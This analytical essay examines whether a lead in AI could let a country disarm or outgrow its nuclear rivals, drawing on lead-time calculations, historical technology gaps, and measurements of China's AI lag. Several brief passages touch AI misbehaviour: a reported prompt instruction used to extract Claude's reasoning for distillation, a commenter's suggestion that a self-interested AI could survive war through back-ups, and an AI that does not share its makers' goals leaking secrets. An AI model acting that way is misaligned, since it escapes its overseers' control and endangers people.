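AI has become much better at hacking. In April 2026, for the first time, an AI model completed a simulated network range run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a practice network where the model must break in and work through a series of steps to reach a goal. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for models that could either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Pimpale bases his forecast about launch-on-warning systems on Anthropic's Mythos model, which he cites as proof that AI can find vulnerabilities.

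The claim that AI is bad at hacking is no longer a reasonable argument that command systems are safe, but neither result measures success against a nuclear command system. The people who build a practice range make sure there is a way through it, but a nuclear network may not have one, since its operators try to prevent it. A model can also retry a range after failing, so one success in several attempts is an impressive result, while an attacker on a nuclear command system might get only one attempt.

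OpenAI's designation is more relevant because it concerns well-defended targets, but it is still a company's judgement about how dangerous a model is in general. Nuclear command systems include equipment that outsiders can't buy or examine, and some of their links have no connection to the internet. Finding one way into each of many important systems is also a different task from blocking every channel in a single system at once. Cyber tests also don't cover sealed letters or officers who already have permission to fire.

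A government can use the same AI to search its own command system for flaws, with the full technical documentation, as often as it likes and without risking a war. The attacker has to work from outside with incomplete information while trying not to alert anyone. This gives the defender a considerable advantage, but engineers still have to write and check a repair for each flaw, then install it in silos and submarines. Some old equipment may be impossible to fix without replacing it. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. A forum post called *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that a state without comparable AI will not strengthen its defences fast enough.

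### Why paralysis makes a poor threat

A state that wants to dominate its rivals would rather threaten them than fight them. Nuclear weapons suit this because showing them to an enemy hardly weakens them. Soviet leaders paraded their missiles through Red Square, and Americans who saw the missiles still couldn't stop them. But a cyberattack usually works only while the target doesn't know about it. If the attacker describes it in enough detail to be believed, the target can fix the flaw it exploits, and if the attacker is vague, the threat looks like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are far better suited to "winning than warning".

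A secret advantage also makes a crisis more dangerous. If one country has secretly compromised the other's command system, it knows it doesn't need to back down, while the other doesn't back down either because it believes its deterrent still works. Gartzke and Lindsay work through the possible outcomes according to whether an intrusion has really occurred, and whether the target has detected it and repaired the damage.

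| What the target detects | If there was no intrusion | If there was an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes likelier, because only one side knows that the balance has shifted |
| An intrusion it can't repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire before it loses the ability to | The rival can briefly coerce the target, or the target may fire before it loses the ability to |
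| An intrusion it has repaired | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

The attacker has its best chance to use a cyberattack as a threat in the case described in the middle row. If the victim knows that its command system is compromised and can't fix it quickly, it might give in. But the chance would soon pass, and Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the victim could go back on any agreement once it had recovered. Even a cooperative victim would need weeks to meet a demand to hand over its nuclear weapons.

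An attacker with superintelligence might have hundreds of flaws to exploit. It could reveal one to prove it was serious and keep the rest secret. This is probably the best answer to Gartzke and Lindsay, who recognise that an attacker might have several ways in. But the victim could respond without finding the other flaws, by disconnecting whatever it didn't trust and giving commanders permission to fire if they lost contact. These steps would make the remaining flaws less useful, but they would also make an accidental launch more likely.

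### Firing for fear of losing control

Many scholars worry less about successful paralysis than about what states will do to avoid it. Schneider counts Andrew Futter's *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) among the works that warn of deliberate escalation, in which a state that no longer trusts its command system strikes first while it still can. The temptation to strike first would be greatest for a country with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, whose law allows nuclear use if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. In an earlier paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, Futter called the relationship between cyber and nuclear weapons "understudied and little understood".

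A government might also respond by putting its forces on alert and letting junior commanders decide when to fire. Schneider thinks this makes accidental use more likely, because even a minor cyberattack could then panic crews who had little time to decide. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a wargame study, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer found that the greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their own cyberweapons and launched more aggressive attacks on enemy nuclear forces. Players whose command systems were vulnerable tended to delegate authority or automate, which the three researchers consider a secondary danger.

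A conventional war could cause the same fear unintentionally. The United States, Russia and China use some satellites and communications systems for both nuclear and conventional operations. James Acton, whom Schneider quotes, argues that each side would have good reasons to attack these systems to win a conventional war, and might badly damage the other's nuclear command system in the process. The victim would then have to guess whether a first strike was coming.

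The evidence so far is more reassuring than these scenarios. Schneider reviews studies of real cyber operations, wargames and survey experiments, and finds that cyberattacks don't generally make crises more violent. People have also been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber problem. But few real cyberattacks have come near a nuclear command system, and none took place when a government believed its rival was months away from superintelligence. Gartzke and Lindsay add that a government that discovered its weakness might compromise. That would be good for peace and would give the leading state some of the influence that advocates of racing promise, at least until the victim repaired its system.

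Lindsay recommends that governments advertise the redundancy of their command systems, so that rivals expect retaliation even after a successful cyberattack. He admits that this is politically difficult. A government has to reveal enough about its back-ups to convince rivals that an attack would fail, without telling them what to attack.

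## How large an AI lead disarmament would need

Every way of disarming a rival takes time to prepare, and a country that tries one has to finish before the rival catches up or finds a defence. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of two or three years on superintelligence would be long enough, and a lead of months might be.

### The Gulf War estimate

Aschenbrenner bases his figure of two or three years on the Gulf War, in which the coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in military technology. With guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He assumes that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the normal pace. At that pace, two or three years would bring 20 to 30 years of progress, matching the coalition's lead.

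The calculation needs a small correction because the rival's own research continues in the meantime. If the leader's military research runs s times faster than normal and the rival's runs at the normal pace, a lead of L years opens a gap of L × (s − 1) years. At ten times the normal pace, a three-year lead opens a gap of 27 years, which is close to what Aschenbrenner claims. At lower speeds the gap shrinks quickly and no longer supports that claim.

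| Speed-up of military research | Gap opened by a three-year lead | Lead needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 years | 20 years |
| 5 times | 12 years | 5 years |
| 10 times | 27 years | 2.2 years |

The coalition could tolerate missing Iraq's mobile missiles because they carried conventional warheads, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Iraq fired about 90 Scuds at Israel and at its own Arab neighbours. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years would not have saved Tel Aviv or Riyadh.

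The coalition had also finished building its weapons before the war. Lockheed won the contract for the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1978 and first flew it in 1981. The aircraft entered service by 1983, more than seven years before it bombed Baghdad. The coalition then spent over five months moving its forces to the Gulf. So the war is evidence about armies that already have better equipment and have trained with it. A country that had just built superintelligence would have better designs but still have its old equipment.

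Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would turn designs into weapons quickly, and that some weapons, such as superhuman hacking, might need hardly any building.

### A simple calculation

Suppose the leading country acquires an AI that is good enough to design a disarming system. It needs F months to design, test, build and field that system. The rival acquires an equally good AI L months after the leader did, and then needs C months to field countermeasures. The leader's system is ready in month F and stops being decisive in month L + C, so the window in which the leader could use it is:

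W = L + C − F

If the window W is negative, the rival has its defence before the leader has its weapon. If the countermeasures take exactly as long to field as the weapon did, the window is as long as the lead. Countermeasures that are quicker to field than the weapon, such as decoys or netting, make the window shorter than the lead.

The numbers in these two cases are invented, to show how the terms interact.

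| | Case A: short lead | Case B: long lead and robotic factories |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (L) | 12 months | 36 months |
| Time to field the system (F) | 24 months | 12 months |
| Time for countermeasures (C) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Window (W) | −6 months, so none | 30 months |
| Window if the rival starts in month 3 on countermeasures that take 18 months without better AI | None | 9 months |

In Case A the rival has its countermeasures six months before the leader finishes. The leader would have a window only if the countermeasures took the rival more than a year. In Case B the leader has two and a half years to use its system, which is a long time to hold a decisive advantage.

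In the last row of the table, the rival responds without waiting for better AI. If it notices the leader's programme in month 3 and spends 18 months on tunnels, decoys and extra launchers, it finishes in month 21, and Case B's window shrinks from 30 months to nine. The shorter window depends on old-fashioned countermeasures working, as MacDonald's results suggest they would. If the leader could quickly see through them, as Pimpale expects, the window would stay close to 30 months.

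A short lead is much more dangerous when the leader has nothing to build. Suppose an AI found a way to locate submarines in the leader's existing sonar recordings, and the navy needed three months to check it. The 12-month lead from Case A would then give a window of 12 + 6 − 3 = 15 months. The rival would see no construction, so it wouldn't start countermeasures early. The leader would still have to deal with the rest of the rival's arsenal.

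### What faster research doesn't shorten

Fielding time includes several kinds of work, and AI research speeds up only some of them. A hypothetical programme might normally need five years of design, three of testing and four of production and deployment. If AI made the design work ten times faster, it would take six months, and the whole programme would take seven and a half years instead of twelve. Even if design took no time, the programme would still take seven years.

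Even Case A's 24 months is therefore optimistic for a large military system. After six months of design, the leader would have 18 months for testing and production, which normally take seven years, so both would have to be almost five times faster. In Case B they would have to be 14 times faster. Simulation can replace some tests, and robots might speed up production a great deal, but the claim that AI scientists would be brilliant isn't evidence for either. Pimpale's forecast of cheaper weapons doesn't help much here because it is more about cost than speed.

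*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats the Trump administration's original three-year schedule for Golden Dome as generous, and as more than enough time for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. A leader with much better AI might finish in less than three years, but with a lead of only one year it would have to finish much sooner.

### Measured speed-ups

The best measurements of how much AI speeds up research come from AI companies, which use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in September 2026 the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

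METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has since produced a more detailed estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused this. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

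The September and November findings conflict less than they appear to. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double. Few outsiders can check the 80 per cent figure, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

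On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The claim in the filing is therefore partly a forecast, and a company preparing to sell shares may have mixed motives for making it.

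The Indian Express reports that in METR's interviews and informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That estimate may be inflated, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. But a wide gap between 12 and 1.9 is also what you would expect if AI sped up the employees' own tasks while experiments and training runs took about as long as before. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress, so the gap could narrow.

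None of these figures measure military research. Anthropic can try a new training method on its own computers, while most weapons need physical tests. If military research ran twice as fast, a three-year lead would be worth only three years of technology, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up is a prediction about much better AI than today's, so the present figures don't refute it, but no measurement yet supports his estimate of two or three years.

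### One step ahead or fifteen

Many arguments for racing assume that at some level of capability, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone whose AI is one level lower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, because progress may be continuous enough that no single step is decisive. To gain a decisive advantage, a country might need AI at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15.

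A 15-level lead would be almost four years if each level took three months, but only 15 weeks if an intelligence explosion cut that to a week per level. This is a problem for the race argument, because fast progress opens a wide gap in capability but leaves the leader too little time to build much hardware before a rival on the same path catches up. The leader would need either a weapon made mostly of software or a rival that couldn't start an intelligence explosion of its own.

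Small improvements can matter more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. If an attacker had to destroy 100 launchers, AI that raised the chance of destroying each one by only a few percentage points could turn almost certain failure into probable success. But the defender's decoys would only have to lower the chance of destroying each launcher slightly to make success unlikely again.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a rival could shorten the lead by stealing the leader's AI. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that stole the model weights, and had the skill and chips to use them, would almost immediately erase most of the lead. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious danger and therefore wants American labs to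 tighten their security.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion might not give any country a decisive advantage, because people would have less time to check each new system and would be more likely to lose control of it.

### When the rival has AI too

The strongest argument against relying on the rival to adapt comes from Cold War history. Intercontinental missiles, hydrogen bombs and missiles with several warheads all threatened to upset deterrence, but each arrived slowly enough for the other side to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers what would have happened if the United States had had a finished intercontinental missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first, the Americans before the Soviets could diversify their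 forces and the Soviets before the Americans attacked. Superintelligence could produce several such advances before a rival had adapted to the first.

On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives its owner time, which helps only if the owner can use it to improve its forces. China could, because it has its own AI industry. Doubts about a first strike would hold the United States back while China improved its forces, and those improvements would renew the doubts. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but hardly any ability to compete in AI, so its weapons would slowly become obsolete unless a country such as China supplied it. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to disarm, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

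Even an essay that expects deterrence to fail for most nuclear states concludes that the United States would "probably not" be able to overcome China's deterrent. This weakens the argument for racing, which is mostly about China. A country close enough to be worth racing is probably close enough to use the time its arsenal gives it. The argument would be stronger if a small lead could grow into a very large one that the rival could not close by copying or stealing.

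The lead a country needs also depends on how much damage its leaders would accept. In the discussion beneath the essay, its author calls this the "size" of a decisive strategic advantage. A democracy that cares about its cities would have to be almost certain of success, so it would need a very large lead. A dictator who was willing to lose several cities might act on a smaller one. A commenter adds that an AI acting on its own behalf could tolerate even more damage, because it could restore itself from back-ups after the war.

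### What a rival can do in the meantime

A rival can raise its alert level within days, long before the AI leader's system is ready, though crews and equipment can't keep this up indefinitely. Pimpale expects these reactions to begin before any of the new systems is complete, because a rival's leaders only have to believe that their deterrent is in danger.

Building more weapons takes longer, but countries can do it without advanced AI. China has added roughly 80 warheads a year since 2020. At that rate it would add 160 during the 24 months of Case A, and a system designed to deal with 600 warheads would face 760 when it was ready. The leader would have to keep enlarging its system, which would lengthen its fielding time. Pimpale accepts that building more warheads would work for a while, until the cost-exchange ratio turned against the rival.

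The rival can also use sabotage to shorten the lead. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres. In the calculation, each month of delay to the leader's system takes a month off the window. A year's delay would close the nine-month window in Case B but leave 18 months of the 30-month one. Pimpale adds that sabotage has to come early, because once the lead is large, the leader already has the AI that matters, and wrecking the next training run won't take it away.

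The leader knows this, so it has a reason to hide its progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses how hard it is to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage can deter only if other states can detect some level of AI progress in time to interrupt it, and if interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI. An intelligence explosion that took a few months inside existing data centres might give other states very little to detect.

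Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country train dangerous systems without the huge data centres that make good targets. They also worry that if AI projects became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a superintelligence. Wildeford is also sceptical of sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

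Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. The first claim seems right to the extent that governments believe the arguments for racing. But the result might still be unstable, because a state that planned to attack early would have to act on its worst-case guess about a project it couldn't see.

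A treaty would avoid some of these dangers. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he thinks the leading country would have no reason to sign. That is true in Case B. In Case A the leader would spend heavily on a system that came too late, and its rival would have built more warheads in response, so the leader would lose very little by accepting a cap. But it wouldn't know which case it was in until it had nearly finished building.

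## How long technological leads have lasted

Cases A and B used invented leads of 12 and 36 months. Real leads between rival powers have lasted from a little over a year to about three decades. Measurements made in 2026 put China four to eight months behind the United States in AI, a shorter gap than any of the past leads below.

### Seven past leads

The table gives separate dates for when the rival first had a working example and when it had enough of them to matter in a war. The second date is partly a matter of judgement.

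| Technology | Leader's first | Rival's first equivalent | Gap | When the rival had a useful force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US test, July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years | Mid-1950s, with bombers that could reach the United States |
| Hydrogen bomb | US test, November 1952 | Soviet test of a two-stage bomb, November 1955 | 3 years | Late 1950s |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet flight, August 1957 | Full-range US flight, November 1958 | 15 months | Early 1960s, when the United States overtook the Soviet Union |
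| Missile with separately aimed warheads | US test, August 1968 | Soviet tests, 1973 | 5 years | From about 1975 |
| Stealth aircraft | US F-117 flight, June 1981 | Russian Su-57 flight, January 2010; Chinese J-20 flight, January 2011 | 29 years | China, from about 2018 |
| Precision strike | US laser-guided bombs in combat, 1968 | Soviet laser-guided bombs, mid-1970s | About 7 years | Russia first fired long-range conventional cruise missiles in war in 2015, 24 years after the United States |
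| "7-nanometre" chips | TSMC in Taiwan, 2018 | SMIC in China, 2021 | 3 years | 2023, when SMIC made a smartphone processor |

A first test doesn't give any country, even the leader, a usable weapon. In mid-1947, two years into its monopoly, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs, according to stockpile figures the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982. None was assembled, and a large team needed about two days to put one together.

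The Soviet Union was the first to fly an intercontinental missile but lost its lead before the missile was of much use. Its R-7 was huge, took hours to prepare, and stood on a few exposed launch pads. Both countries had their first intercontinental missiles ready for war around the end of 1959. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, while the United States was preparing to build hundreds of missiles.

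The gaps also depend on which systems are compared. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew almost 30 years after the American F-117, but only about 20 years after the prototype of the F-22, which flew in 1990. The F-22 is more advanced than the J-20 and had already been in service for five years when the J-20 first flew. A rival may also be late because it isn't trying. The Pentagon first reported in 2015 that China had put several separately aimed warheads on a missile, 47 years after the first American test, but many analysts think China could have done it much earlier and didn't see the need.

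### Why some rivals caught up quickly

American officials overestimated how long their atomic monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied that design. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which suggests Soviet scientists would have had a bomb by about 1951 without it.

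Some of the information other countries needed to build a bomb was public. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and a few days later the US government published the Smyth Report, which described the project and the ways of producing bomb material. Physicists abroad then knew which methods were worth the money.

A lack of material and factories slowed the Soviet Union more than a lack of ideas did. It had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants to turn it into plutonium. Its first large reactor started up in June 1948, and its first bomb test followed 14 months later. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, but Britain also had to build the plants and didn't test a bomb until October 1952.

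The gaps for the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile were short partly because the rival already had its own programme. Soviet physicists had worked on hydrogen bombs for years before the first American test, and the United States was developing its Atlas missile when the Soviet R-7 flew. These cases are the closest historical match to AI, where American and Chinese companies are working on the same problems with similar methods.

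### Why stealth and chips took longer

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. Before the First World War, Germany needed only about three years to answer HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete, because German shipyards and steelworks already did similar work. China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters.

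Espionage hasn't removed the difficulty of copying advanced military technology. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal files on American military aircraft, but early J-20s still reportedly flew with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. A spy can steal the drawings for a turbine blade much more easily than the experience of the engineers who make it.

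Chip-making has the same problem, and export controls add to it. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with older machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

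A rival that can build a technology may still fail to use it well. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that an innovation spreads quickly when it is cheap and armed forces don't have to reorganise much to adopt it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to change how it trains, promotes and fights, so few countries have ever had a serious carrier fleet. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918 but had lost its lead by the Second World War, when the American and Japanese navies were better at using carriers.

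In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. He finds that for technologies with many uses, such as electricity or computers, the country that spreads them most widely gains more than the one that invents them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, spread machine tools through its industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs, but Japan fell behind in using computers across the rest of its economy.

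Ding's argument weakens the claim that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, since a country could come second and still benefit more from it. But he explains the spread of technology mainly by the supply of people with the right skills, and AGI could supply those skills. Companies that could use AI engineers running in a data centre wouldn't have to wait for universities to train people. They would still have to reorganise their work and replace equipment, which is the part of the historical pattern most likely to continue.

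Gilli and Gilli's argument implies that if weapons designed by AI are even more complex than today's, a rival will take longer to copy them, but the leader will also take longer to build them. AI models are much easier to copy than aircraft, because a copy of the file does everything the original does.

### How far behind China is in AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, regularly estimates the gap, as do two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each finds the older American model that a new model matches, then counts the months between the two release dates. Most of the estimates cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best of these are Chinese.

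The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, CAISI (2026) on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open models, overall | About 3 months |
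| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

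The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the tests differ. The gap in AISI's series narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, but the July result came from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind, though long attacks are closer to what a military hacker would need.

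Developers' own figures make the gap look smaller. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI included tests that developers couldn't have seen in advance, and V4 Pro did worse on those. Z.ai claimed that its model GLM-5.2 had coding ability between that of two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

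Other measures differ on whether the lead is shrinking. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of public tests, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. But only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and a small difference in scores can still take months to close. Measuring the lead in months can also mislead. The average gap in Epoch AI's May estimate was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart.

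The gap may now be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that tighter limits on renting American chips and copying American models could widen the gap to nine months, but didn't say who made that estimate. In July, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. AISI had already warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months might not hold for the large jump that American models made in April.

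These estimates all compare released models. If American companies are holding back much better models, the real lead is longer, though Chinese companies may be holding some back too. Still, even eight months is shorter than the lead in Case A, which gave the leader no opportunity for a disarming strike. Aschenbrenner's two or three years would be three to nine times the current lag.

### How followers copy AI

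A follower can learn from a leader's published results, or just from seeing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months, some with much less computing power. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers.

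Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can also distil a competitor's model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

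By the autumn Anthropic was accusing at least seven companies of distilling Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It said Alibaba added an instruction to each question that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then trained several of its Qwen models on that reasoning. These are accusations by a competitor, and several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

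Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match most of a leading model's abilities with several times less computing power. But distilled models get worse as they get smaller, and a company still has to train its model by trial and error. Epoch doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold gap in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did together. Even a company that learned a leader's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

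The leader can also make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. That might not be enough. Epoch cites evidence that about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a strong model from early 2025, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90 per cent cut would leave 10 billion, and a 99 per cent cut would leave 1 billion. The reported cut is also Anthropic's own early measurement and covers only the data it knows about. The next few Chinese models will be better evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

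Theft of the model weights could erase most of a lead at once. Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. Weights also spread easily once they leave the developer. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Tacit knowledge protects AI less than it protects jet engines. Some of the knowledge needed for AI, such as how to keep a training run from failing, is still in people's heads, and a rival could hire those people. But if an AI model did the research, much of the skill would be in its weights, and anyone who stole them would get that skill along with the product.

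### When the leader's AI does the research

None of the technologies in the table of past leads sped up its own improvement, with the partial exception of chips, which engineers use to design better chips. People did the research in both the leading and the following country at roughly the same speed, so a follower who learned from the leader could catch up. The historical record therefore doesn't establish what would happen if AI did the research in one country and people did it in the other.

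Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that technology would leak far less from a country in an intelligence explosion, because spying, hiring and reverse engineering all happen at human speed. If Chinese engineers needed a year to work out how an American product was made, and American progress was running at a hundred times the normal rate, the product would be far out of date by the time they finished. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would put a country 4.5 years ahead of a rival working at the normal pace, and at a hundred times, almost 50 years ahead.

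Kokotajlo also thinks there would be fewer leaks. Once AI systems did all the important research, no human would know the secrets, so rivals would have nobody to recruit or bribe. He thinks it would be much easier to stop the AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. The leader's AI would also be better at defending its networks than the follower's AI would be at breaking into them.

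One objection is that the follower would have AI too, which should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with a finished product and whatever the inventor has published. Kokotajlo accepts this if both sides have similarly good AI. But he thinks that in a fast enough explosion, AI six months behind would be far worse at research, and a copied product would probably be obsolete even if copying took only a month or two.

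The disagreement is mostly about how much a six-month lag would matter. Today a six-month-old model is somewhat worse than the newest one at most tasks and much worse at a few. At the speeds Kokotajlo has in mind, the older model might be as capable as a very good engineer, and the newer one so capable that no engineer could keep up with it. No measurement yet shows progress anywhere near that fast.

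His argument about secrecy also depends on the leader controlling its AI and guarding the weights. If no human knows the secrets, a rival can't bribe anyone for them, but the weights become a more valuable target because they contain nearly everything. An AI that didn't share its makers' goals might leak secrets. People would also still run the data centres, at least at first.

Even so, today's lags probably understate how long a lead would last in an intelligence explosion. Companies now sell access to their best models, which makes distillation possible, but they can stop selling it. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, because the defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. A company that kept its best AI for its own research would protect its lead even better, but it would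 lose the sales that help pay for its computers.

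## Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country with a long enough lead in AI might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. If its economy grew much faster than the others for long enough, it would produce most of the world's output, even if its rivals kept their governments and missiles. Whether this could happen within a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, depends on the gap between growth rates. If AI made every economy grow at 30 per cent a year, the world would be far richer, but each country's share of output would stay the same.

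### What a growth gap does to shares

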